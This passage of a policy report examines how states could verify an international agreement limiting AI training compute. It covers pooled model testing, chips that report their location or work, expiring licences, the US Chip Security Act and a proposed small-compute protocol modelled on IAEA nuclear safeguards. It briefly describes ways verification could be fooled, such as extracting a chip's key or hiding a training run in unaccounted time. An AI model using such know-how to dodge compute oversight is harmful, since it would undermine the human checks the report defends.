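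Even the cheapest column would be a burden for some members. By the earlier estimate, a country with five covered clusters could run its chip registry for a little under $400,000 a year. Such a country might have no AI developer, so spending more than twice that amount on reading test reports would make little sense. Three or four such countries could share one office instead.

### Pooling the work

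Governments have begun to share some of this work. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, ten other countries have set up bodies like the British institute, often with British help. An international network of AI institutes started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member, which limits what the network could do for an agreement that includes both China and the United States.

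British, American and Singaporean specialists led the network's first joint test, which assessed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Singapore led a later round that compared safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. A Kenyan or Indian evaluator has an advantage over one in London in this kind of work, so a country with a small budget could still produce original results on a narrow subject.

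These exercises avoided the hardest problem, which is getting the developer to trust every institute taking part. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 and run it without the developer's permission, but a joint test of an unreleased model would need that trust. OpenAI might give Britain a model with the safeguards turned off but refuse to share it with ten governments at once, and it would have a fair security argument for refusing.

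The British institute's Inspect is a free, open-source program for running evaluations. Each test consists of a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the model, in a closed environment if the task needs one, and logs every step. Two institutes that use it can compare their settings line by line, and an official in a third country can read the log to see where the model failed or succeeded by luck.

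Inspect does not include the access, the secure building or the most valuable test questions. If evaluators publish a test, developers can train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, so the best tests stay private. A small member therefore has to trust a test it has never seen. The coalition could let one specialist from each region examine the private tests after promising to keep them secret, which would also give those specialists experience their colleagues at home lack.

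Ten governments contributing $500,000 each could fund a reproduction team of the size in the table. If several regions did this, an agreement could require two of the teams to confirm any result that would block a model's release or support an accusation against a member. It could also bar the developer's home government from running either team. Access on equal terms would be harder to arrange. If a regional team receives the model two weeks after the British institute, it will be checking a decision that the developer has already acted on.

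## Would chips that report on themselves let weaker states join?

A national authority spends much of its time finding out where AI chips are and how people use them. Hardware-enabled verification would get some of that information from the chips or from devices attached to them. If it worked, a state with three officials might meet duties that would otherwise take a dozen. Some designs would only locate a chip or record its work, while others would let somebody stop it from running.

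### Timing a signal

A location check uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and returns the result. The server times the reply and confirms the signature with a matching public key, which does not reveal the secret. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

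Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond through air and about 200 km through glass fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so

largest possible distance = speed × delay ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's answer 5 milliseconds after querying it. Light travels 300 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km away, or 500 km if the signal went entirely through fibre. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, and a round trip would take at least 12.7 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Hainan.

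A long delay proves much less, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A chip that responds after 20 milliseconds could be in Hainan or in the next street on a slow connection. Using several servers helps, because each response time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error of that size.

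That is accurate enough to show that a chip is in South-East Asia rather than China. It would not always show which country's register the chip belongs in, since Johor Bahru, where Malaysia has many data centres, is about 25 km from central Singapore. It also could not show whether 48 chips are in one building or three, which determines whether they count as a covered cluster under MIRI's draft.

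The private key is the weak point. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. But they see an advantage for states with secrets to protect, because the check needs no visit and can reveal only a chip's general location.

Someone trusted has to run the servers, which have to be fairly close to the chips. The host state has to require owners to keep their chips connected, which is easy by comparison.

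Location checks are the closest of these designs to general use. The CAIS Action Fund, an American campaign group, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates location from signal delays and the readings servers send about their condition, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

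The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if they were all B200s, they would amount to little more than 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. It will keep sending people to check customers' sites, which suggests it does not consider the tool enough by itself.

### Signed reports and records of work

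The chip can use the same private key to sign a report on its identity and its firmware, the basic software that controls it. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and signs it. A verifier compares the fingerprint with the maker's list of approved versions. A match is good evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has swapped in unapproved firmware, but it doesn't show who is renting the chip.

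These signed reports are already a commercial product. The chipmaker issues the keys and the list of approved firmware, and the owner runs the reporting software. But Voltgrid News, citing the website Tech Times, reports that Nvidia limits support for the kind Fleet Intelligence uses to Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are both newer than the H100.

Recording what a chip does is much harder. The chip would log which programs it ran and for how long, and the data centre would use the logs to account for all its chips' time. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results matched. The data centre would then have to show that too little time was left over for a violation.

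The records have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. In 90 days, 1,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. If the records account for 97 per cent of that time, the other 3 per cent could hide a training run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is well below the level at which the draft bans training, but nine times the level at which a developer needs permission. To rule out a run without permission, the records would have to account for about 99.7 per cent of the time.

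Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the basic problem of confirming which program a chip ran when its owner has tried to disguise it. Until researchers solve this, a host state could collect the logs but could not rely on them against a determined cheat. The state would also need outside inspectors and access to a trusted cluster where it could rerun the chips' work.

### Licences that expire

A chip could also be built to run only while it holds a signed permit, which somebody would have to renew every few weeks or months. The permit proves little about where the chip is or what it is doing. It would still appeal to a weak state because a smuggled chip would stop working once its permit expired, even if no official ever found it.

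Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, has pursued this idea in Congress. In May 2025 Reuters reported his plan for rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia says its own tool maps a customer's chips, monitors their health and checks that nobody has altered them, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), but none of these functions would switch a chip off.

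The chipmaker would have to build the function into the chip, and the licence issuer would have to be available all the time. If the issuer's service failed, chips in hospitals and universities could stop working along with the smuggled ones.

### Monitors on the cables, and FlexHEG

Inspectors could instead monitor the network cables, which would work even if they did not trust the chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A device called a network tap copies some of that traffic, and trusted computers check whether the declared work would have produced it. If not, the chips were doing something else.

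Engineers have begun small trials. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more useful than a demonstration by the developers. Nobody yet knows how to prove from network traffic alone that a large cluster did only the declared work.

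A cruder option is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside, which could answer users' questions but not usefully join a training run spread over many groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to visit. The limit suits an agreement about very large training runs much better than it suits MIRI's draft, because 128 H100s working alone would pass 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days.

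Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these functions in a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips its chip communicates with. An enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The guarantees are called flexible because the parties could load new rules later.

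In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Two years later, the trials that Amodo describes still involve racks rather than whole data centres. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. Network taps and FlexHEG processors both need a manufacturer that every side trusts, and technicians to install and inspect them. A weak host would probably borrow the technicians, but it would have to guard the equipment between their visits.

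### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, not to support a treaty. But because American companies design most AI chips, the act could have more influence than any treaty proposal on whether exported chips report their location.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Senators were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. The set probably includes this bill.

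Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It tells the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The options include:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- attestations, in which companies vouch for where their chips are
- location signals, which a chip would send when it comes online

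The department would choose, and one option could be enough, so it could satisfy the act with inspections alone, without changing any chips. The deadlines are also longer than in the original bill.

| Step | Deadline in the March 2026 text | If the bill became law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism for exported chips | One year (180 days in the 2025 bill) | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | One year (180 days in the 2025 bill) | December 2027 |
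| Assess stronger mechanisms | Two years (one year in the 2025 bill) | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if the department wants them | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" visits could give owners time to move incriminating equipment. An agreement would have the same problem if it relied on visits that owners could predict. Another clause would let the department record where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants to make this compulsory because a later treaty could use the records. If Washington agreed to share them, they would give many countries most of a first draft of their register.

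The chip industry doubts that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

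Both sides could be right, because they may mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia already has a tool that locates the chips of customers who cooperate. Building one that a well-funded smuggler cannot fool is much harder, and nobody has shown one working on a large scale. Trade associations want such a demonstration before the act takes effect, but the CAIS Action Fund objects that companies cannot test the technology worldwide without first deploying it.

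The free-market R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that using the defence bill is limiting debate on the proposal, and that the act would give hackers new places to attack. That risk is modest for a function that only reports a location, but it would be serious for one that could switch off every advanced chip in a country.

A treaty would also have to correct an imbalance in the act, which applies only to chips in foreign countries. If other countries joined an agreement on the act's terms, their chips would report to the US government, but chips in the United States, where most of the world's chips are, would not have to report to anyone.

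### Which duties would such chips take over?

Chips that report on themselves could take over part of the work of the registry and of border checks, and later perhaps much of the monitoring of chip use. The next table covers the main duties from MIRI's draft, along with model evaluation.

| Duty | What the chips could do | What the state would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips | List newer chips that are online, with a rough location | Owners, customers and exact addresses; a way to find older or disconnected chips |
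| Control transfers and exports | Show that a chip has moved or stopped answering | Officers to search cargo, question the importer and prosecute |
| Open sites to inspectors | Reduce the number of routine visits | The legal power to enter, and somebody to use it |
| Monitor use | Record the work, once the technology is ready | A law that makes owners and tenants accept monitoring |
| Evaluate models | Help confirm that the model in use is the one that passed | People who can judge the tests, at home or abroad |
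| Restrict research and protect whistleblowers | Nothing | The same agency, courts and laws as before |

Such chips could help a great deal in the example of the leased building. Suppose the 10,000 chips there were new ones that had to check in. When somebody first connected them, a server would detect 10,000 chips in a country whose register lists 2,000. A circle with a radius of 32 km covers about 3,200 square kilometres, but few customers in an area that size draw 14 megawatts. The three officials could probably find the building with one call to the electricity company, though the same call would not help them find three servers.

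But the chips in the original example were H100s, and older chips will be around for years. If every new chip reported from now on, and world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, older chips would make up 30 per cent of that capacity after one year and 3 per cent after three. Today's chips could still fill 1,700 buildings of 10,000 H100s each, less any that had worn out. Most states could not afford to replace them, so officials would still need sales records and visits to find them.

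A smuggler could also keep new chips off the internet. The alert would then be a chip's failure to respond, and investigators would start with the last known owner, perhaps an importer in Malaysia. But a chip also stops responding when it breaks, when a technician puts it in a cupboard or when the network fails, so somebody has to find out the cause.

The saving in staff might therefore be fairly small. In the earlier estimate, a registry office in a country with 100 covered clusters needed 1,300 working days a year for reports, visits and leads. Suppose that automatic reports save 150 of the 200 days that staff spend reviewing declarations. Suppose also that inspectors visit each site every second year, which saves 200 days, and follow half as many leads, which saves 350. The office would still need 600 working days a year.

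The alerts add new work. If the country has 20,000 chips and 5 per cent of them unexpectedly stop responding during the year, the office has 1,000 alerts to explain. Spending an hour on each, and making 50 visits for the cases that a phone call does not settle, takes about 325 days of staff time. That brings the total to 925 days, so the office needs about five people for this work instead of six or seven. A country with five clusters, where reports and visits take up little of the office's time, would save almost nothing.

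In model evaluation, the chips could do one narrow job well, which is to check that a developer's customers get the same model that the evaluators tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a trusted execution environment, a protected area on some AI chips that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. They also warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a powerful state. Even a secure chip could not show whether the evaluation measured the right thing.

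States with adequate laws but few staff would gain most from chips that report on themselves. A government without the power to enter a building gets little from an alert about it. It may even be worse off, because the international body would probably see the same alert. The government could then no longer honestly say that it knew nothing about the leased building, and would have to explain why it had known for three weeks and done nothing.

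### Who would hold the keys?

The main objection to relying on such chips is that a state would depend less on its own officials and more on chip makers and the governments that regulate them. Nvidia's announcement, for example, presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their chips for audits by the American agency BIS, and does not mention access for the governments of the countries where the chips are. Malaysia could have thousands of chips reporting their location from its territory and still have to ask a company or a foreign government where they were.

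Buyers have little bargaining power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval. The executive also worried that the new American export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

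China's objection is more fundamental. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

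A publicly known location check is not a back door, but China has no easy way to make sure that the chip has no other, hidden functions. An expiring licence would let foreigners disable the chip even if it worked exactly as advertised, so a government that expects a conflict with the United States has good reason to refuse such a licence.

A small country faces a different choice because it already depends on Nvidia for chips, repairs and sales records, and its own officials may be overworked or open to bribes. It could cheaply reduce its dependence on Nvidia by legally requiring every data centre to send the national authority the same location reports it prepares for the Americans.

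An international body could also take over the most important parts. This is fairly simple for location checks. Public keys are not secret, so the maker could give the body a copy of its full list of them. The body could then run its own servers in several countries and check the signatures itself instead of relying on Nvidia to do so. Any member with a competent engineer could do the same.

That would not reveal whether the maker had kept copies of the private keys or hidden an extra function in the chip. Inspectors would have to compare the finished chip with its published design, and Baker and colleagues list doing this reliably as an open problem. They also describe suppliers that the verifier does not trust as a severe security challenge. China could make its own chips for its own data centres, but then the United States would have to trust those chips.

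A harder question about licences is who should have the power to switch off a country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For example, the body could divide a signing key among five members so that any three could use it together. If switching off a country's chips required that key, no single government could do it, and the chips would keep running unless three members agreed to switch them off.

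With an expiring licence, a disagreement would have the opposite effect. Renewal would need three signatures, so three members could shut down a country's data centres by not signing, without accusing it of anything. Small states would be the most exposed, because few would hold a share of the key. An agreement could avoid this by having licences renew automatically unless three of the five members objected. A smuggled chip could still lose its licence, but only after somebody noticed it was missing.

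## How did nuclear safeguards admit states with little nuclear material?

MIRI's draft has no reduced terms for a country with few AI chips, and chips that report on themselves would save such a country almost no work. Diplomats faced a similar problem with uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. Many of those members had no reactor and very little nuclear material. In 1974 the IAEA drew up a short addition to the standard agreement for such states, the small quantities protocol (SQP), which suspends most of the procedures. This made joining easier, but it also suspended the checks that would have shown whether a state still qualified for the lighter terms. The IAEA has been trying to correct that since 2005.

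### What the full agreement requires

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and a state accepts them by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements follow a 1972 model known as INFCIRC/153, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints. Each agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Part I contains the main promises, and Part II contains the procedures.

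For a country with a nuclear industry, Part II involves a lot of work:

- The state sends an initial report on all its nuclear material, which the IAEA uses to set up an inventory.
- It describes the design of each facility, as early as possible before nuclear material goes in.
- It records what arrives, leaves and gets lost, and sends the IAEA regular accounts.
- It admits inspectors. Ad hoc inspections check the initial report and later changes to it, routine inspections check the regular accounts, and special inspections follow an unusual loss or a gap in the information.

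Nuclear safeguards depend on the state system of accounting and control (SSAC), the state's own arrangement for recording and controlling its nuclear material. Inspectors take independent measurements to test the SSAC's findings, so if a state has no working system, they have no findings to test.

### How little is a small quantity?

Paragraph 37 of the model agreement lets any state exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards, up to set limits. To qualify for a protocol, a state has to stay within those limits.

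| Material | Most a state may have |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium together, by a weighted count | 1 kg |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5 per cent enrichment | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5 per cent enrichment or below | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Enrichment is, in practice, the share of uranium-235, the kind that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is weighted more heavily the closer it is to weapons grade. A state multiplies the weight of its uranium by the enrichment if the enrichment is 20 per cent or more, and by five times the square of the enrichment if it is lower. The 1 kg allowance therefore covers 1.1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, 5 kg at 20 per cent, or 125 kg at 4 per cent, a typical level for power station fuel (125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1).

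The IAEA's working figure for the plutonium needed for a bomb is 8 kg, so the limit leaves a wide margin. The margin is much thinner for natural uranium, since 10 tonnes is enough for a bomb if the state can enrich it or run it through a reactor. A separate condition in the 1974 text addresses this by barring the state from having any nuclear material in a facility, meaning a reactor, an enrichment plant or a similar installation.

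States that meet both conditions typically use nuclear material for uses such as shielding in medical and industrial equipment, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013). They must still keep an accounting system and report imports and exports at least once a year. The guide suggests that two people could do most of the work alongside other jobs.

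### Why the 1974 text could not be checked

The 1974 text of the small quantities protocol suspended the initial report and all inspections. As Mayhew and Pirnavskaia explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, the IAEA therefore could not confirm that a state qualified. It agreed to a protocol unless information called the state's eligibility into question.

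A state with 3 kg of plutonium in a laboratory would have been over the limit, so its protocol should have stopped applying and inspectors should have regained their rights. But the IAEA would have known about the plutonium only if the state disclosed it, or if an import record or an intelligence report revealed it. An honest state also had no way to prove that its laboratory was empty.

In June 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the system. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, gave the board a choice between abolishing and revising the protocols. He preferred abolition, which would have put every state under the same reports and routine inspections. The board chose revision that September, when 76 states had protocols in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes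 Safeguards Loophole* (2005).

| Rule | 1974 text | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an accounting system | Yes | Yes |
| Report imports and exports every year | Yes | Yes |
| Send an initial report | No | Yes, even if the state has nothing |
| Update the IAEA on material in use outside facilities | No | Yes |
| Give notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material enters it | As soon as the state decides to build or authorise it |
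| Accept inspections | No | Ad hoc and special, but not routine |
| When the protocol stops applying | The state passes a limit or puts material in a facility | The state passes a limit or decides to build a facility |

States that had or planned a nuclear facility lost their eligibility, even if the facility was empty. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that this affected "only a few countries".

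The revision kept most of the savings in inspectors' time. Routine inspections of a hospital's uranium shielding would find very little. A right to inspect can deter a false report even if inspectors rarely use it.

Lighter safeguards may still be inadequate where neighbours distrust each other. *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that states in a future Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction should give up their small quantities protocols. Eleven of them would have to pay for full safeguards, perhaps with help from a fund set up by their richer neighbours.

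### Twenty years of letters

The board could not replace the old text on its own, because each state had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters with the IAEA. Some states took a very long time. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia counted 26 states still on the 1974 text in April 2022. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 13 states still had the 1974 text on 30 June 2025 and 86 had the 2005 text. Together, these two groups make up just over half of the 191 states with safeguards agreements.

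The IAEA now draws no conclusion about states that have kept the 1974 protocol text. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA reached a conclusion about nuclear material in 175 of 190 states for that year, and that the other 15 all had 1974 protocols. The IAEA reached no conclusion about those 15 because it has no initial report from them and no right to inspect them, not because it suspects them. In June 2026 the EU (2026) said that the IAEA still could not draw conclusions about the remaining states, and urged them to update their protocols or give them up.

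For most of these states, the obstacles seem to have been administrative. Many are developing countries with no nuclear activity and few relevant laws. Before one of them can amend its protocol, several ministries that rarely work together may have to approve a letter on a subject none of them knows well. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia found that a "safeguards champion" helps, meaning someone in the government who understands the subject and keeps the process moving. At the end of 2021, a quarter of the states with protocols had not named a contact for safeguards.

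A government in this position also had little reason to amend its protocol quickly. Amending it meant preparing a report and receiving inspectors, while leaving it unchanged required nothing of the government that year. The IAEA helps with the work, but only if the government asks.

### Saudi Arabia's protocol

Saudi Arabia had a more political reason for wanting the 1974 text. It applied for a protocol in 2005, just as the IAEA was preparing to tighten the rules. Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections* reports that the United States, the European Union and Australia pressed the kingdom to withdraw the request or agree to inspections anyway. All three were worried about reports linking it to Iraq's former nuclear programme and to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology on the black market. Dawn's *US pressing Saudis to accept full N-inspection* describes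 a possible compromise in which Riyadh would sign the protocol but promise to admit inspectors if the IAEA asked.

The Saudi government replied that it had no reactors and no banned material (Arab News' *Nuclear Pact Was Signed at Riyadh’s Initiative* (2005)). IAEA officials said they had no reason to doubt it, and 75 other countries already had the same terms. The board approved the agreement on 16 June, the same month it called such protocols a weakness. It would have been hard to refuse one applicant an exemption that so many others had, particularly when the rules gave the IAEA no way to check any of them.

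The protocol took effect in January 2009, more than three years after the board had abandoned the text it was based on. It continued to draw complaints. Crisis Group quotes Iran's representative telling the board that Saudi Arabia had a "very non-transparent nuclear program" and no duty to host inspectors. Iran had its own reasons to complain, but it was right about the inspectors.

Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol when it wanted nuclear power. Its energy minister announced the decision in September 2023 without giving a date, according to VOA (2024), and made a formal request in July 2024. Saudi Arabia (2024) told the IAEA's annual conference that it had completed the main preparations for regulating nuclear activities by the time of the request. Ahmad (2024) notes in *Small Quantities Protocol to Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement* that full safeguards also require a working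 accounting system, a first inventory and trained staff. The protocol ended on 31 December 2024.

Inspectors can now check what Saudi Arabia declares, but critics want them to have better means of finding anything it leaves out. A nuclear cooperation deal that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 could let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium to 20 per cent. According to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026), the deal does not require an additional protocol, which would give the IAEA more information and access to more places. It limits the extra safeguards to declared facilities where the two countries cooperate.

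### A small-compute protocol

The nuclear experience suggests that an agreement can excuse a state with little of the controlled material from most procedures, as long as it keeps the ones that show the state still has little. The same approach could work for AI chips. The hypothetical protocol sketched here uses the thresholds in MIRI's draft.

It needs an eligibility limit, and one way to set it is to ask how many chips could break the main rule between one yearly declaration and the next. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At the fast speed its drafters assume, about 10^15 operations a second for each H100, the number is

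10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 32 chips.

At the slower speed used for most estimates so far, the answer would be about 80. The lower figure is safer, and 32 chips make up four standard servers. The protocol could then read:

1. A state qualifies if it has no more than 32 H100-equivalents, counting every group of 8 or more, and has not built or approved a data centre that would take it over that limit.
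2. It declares its chips, their owners and their locations within 30 days of joining, and once a year after that. A state with no chips declares that it has none.
3. It gives 60 days' notice before any import of 8 H100-equivalents or more.
4. It opens any site within 24 hours if the international body asks, but receives no routine inspections.
5. The protocol ends automatically on the day the state passes the limit or approves a data centre that would take it over.

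The ban on large training runs would stay in force, like the promises in Part I of a safeguards agreement. So would the rule that a developer needs permission for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The state would not have to update its register every 90 days, give notice when chips move within the country, host continuous monitoring or run a separate agency to watch researchers.

Even a declaration of "none" is useful, because somebody has to ask the universities, the telephone company and the army before signing it. The international body can then compare the declaration with chip makers' sales records and other members' export records. If 200 chips went to a country that declared none, either the declaration is knowingly false or the government has not been told about the chips, and either case justifies a visit.

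Two officials working half-time could probably manage this. At the $70,000 salary assumed earlier, with some money for travel and legal advice, the cost would be under $100,000 a year, compared with the earlier estimate of a little under $400,000 for a country with five clusters. The officials would still need the legal power to demand answers and enter buildings.

This saving reduces assurance. At the fast speed, 32 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in less than four days, so between visits the international body would mostly rely on the university to ask for permission. Parties unwilling to accept that risk could not offer the protocol. If they were concerned only about runs above 10^25 FLOP, they could set the limit ten times higher, at about 320 chips, and admit many more states on these terms.

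### From one university cluster to a foreign data centre

Suppose a country's only AI chips are 24 H100s at its main university. It joins the agreement in January and declares the chips, and inspectors visit once to count them. Nothing else happens until September, when the government approves a foreign company's plan for a data centre with 10,000 H100s.

The protocol ends that day, before construction starts. If construction takes 14 months, the country has that long to set up a proper registry office, write the rules for tenants and arrange for monitoring. Under a rule copied from the 1974 text, it would not have to tell anyone about the site until six months before the chips arrived, and inspectors would have no right to look at the site before then.

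The government has the most bargaining power just before it approves the project. The chips alone would cost about $310 million, so a fee of $400,000 a year for a registry office would hardly affect the company's decision. The company should pay the fee to the treasury, because the officials need to be independent of the companies they oversee, as the IAEA advises for nuclear regulators. The government could also require the company to identify its customers and to keep the chips switched off until the international body has accepted the new register.

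Growth at the university would be harder to handle. It could add one more H100 server and stay exactly at the limit, but two servers of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would exceed the limit by themselves. The country would then move to full duties, even if nobody outside the computer science department knew about the purchase. Imposing those duties immediately would give the university a reason not to report the second server, so a year to adapt would be reasonable for a small excess, provided that inspectors could visit the cluster during that time.

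### Where chips differ from uranium

A reactor takes years to build and is easy to recognise, so a rule based on the decision to build one gives plenty of warning. But a company can buy AI chips in bulk within months and put them in an existing building. In the earlier example of the leased building, the government never approved anything called a data centre. A country could declare 24 chips in January and host 10,000 by July, enough to break the training ban within days.

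The protocol would therefore have to rely on the sellers as well as the buyer. Members that make or export chips could refuse to send a state more than its limit until it had accepted full duties. Nuclear exporters do something similar through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 countries that coordinate their export rules. In 2011, at American urging, the group made more intrusive safeguards a condition for buying the most sensitive technology. The Arms Control Association says the 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia shows how such a condition can weaken when a supplier badly wants the deal. Export limits would not stop smugglers either, though a smuggler would have to get 10,000 chips without any large seller noticing where they went.

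Computing power can also be rented abroad, which has no close nuclear equivalent. A developer in a country with no chips could rent 1,000 H100s elsewhere and reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, for about $2.1 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. The country could still truthfully declare that it has no chips. The protocol should therefore count large rentals by a state's residents as well as chips on its soil. Cloud companies would have to supply the rental figures, since two half-time officials could not find them.

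The last difference is that chips become more useful every year as training methods improve, while a kilogram of plutonium is no more useful for making a bomb than it was in 1972. Paragraph 37 can therefore stay as it is. At the rates given earlier, the 32-chip limit would have to drop to between 5 and 11 chips after one year to give the same assurance, so a state could lose its eligibility without buying any more chips.

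An agreement could slow this down by setting the limit for several years at a time and accepting more risk towards the end of each period. But new limits would have to bind every member on a fixed date, whereas the IAEA changed its protocol by writing to each government and waiting for a reply. A state would therefore have to accept, when it joined, that its lighter terms might not last.

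## How does the IAEA help states meet their safeguards duties, and how well does it work?

While Saudi Arabia was preparing to give up its small quantities protocol, it was one of seven countries in the pilot of COMPASS, a programme the IAEA launched in 2020 to strengthen the national offices on which safeguards depend. COMPASS is a useful test of how much an international body can help a weak national authority.

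### What the national office adds

In a state system of accounting and control, each nuclear facility keeps accounts of its material, and its staff periodically measure what is actually there. The national authority checks the results before they go to the IAEA. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field checks in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), but its inspectors still start from figures that states give them.

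Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 20 tonnes of uranium, receives 100 tonnes and ships 95. It should have 25 tonnes left, but its staff find only 24.8. The missing 200 kg might be stuck in the pipes, or somebody might have stolen it. But if the scale that weighed the incoming uranium reads 0.2 per cent too high, the factory received 200 kg less than its books show, and nothing is missing.

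A competent national authority tests the scale a factory uses to weigh nuclear material before it sends the factory's figures to the IAEA. If a weak authority forwards the figures unchecked, the IAEA has to find the cause of any errors. AI chips are easier to account for, because an official can count them exactly and read their serial numbers. But a chip registry office would be just as little help if it forwarded data-centre companies' reports without checking them.

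### Where national systems fall short

The IAEA describes the weaknesses of national systems in a yearly report to its board. It restricts the full text to governments and normally publishes only the opening statement and summary, but the website Arms Control Law has a copy of *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). The last column of this table is a judgement about which part of a government could fix each problem.

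| Problem in 2019 | How common it was | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
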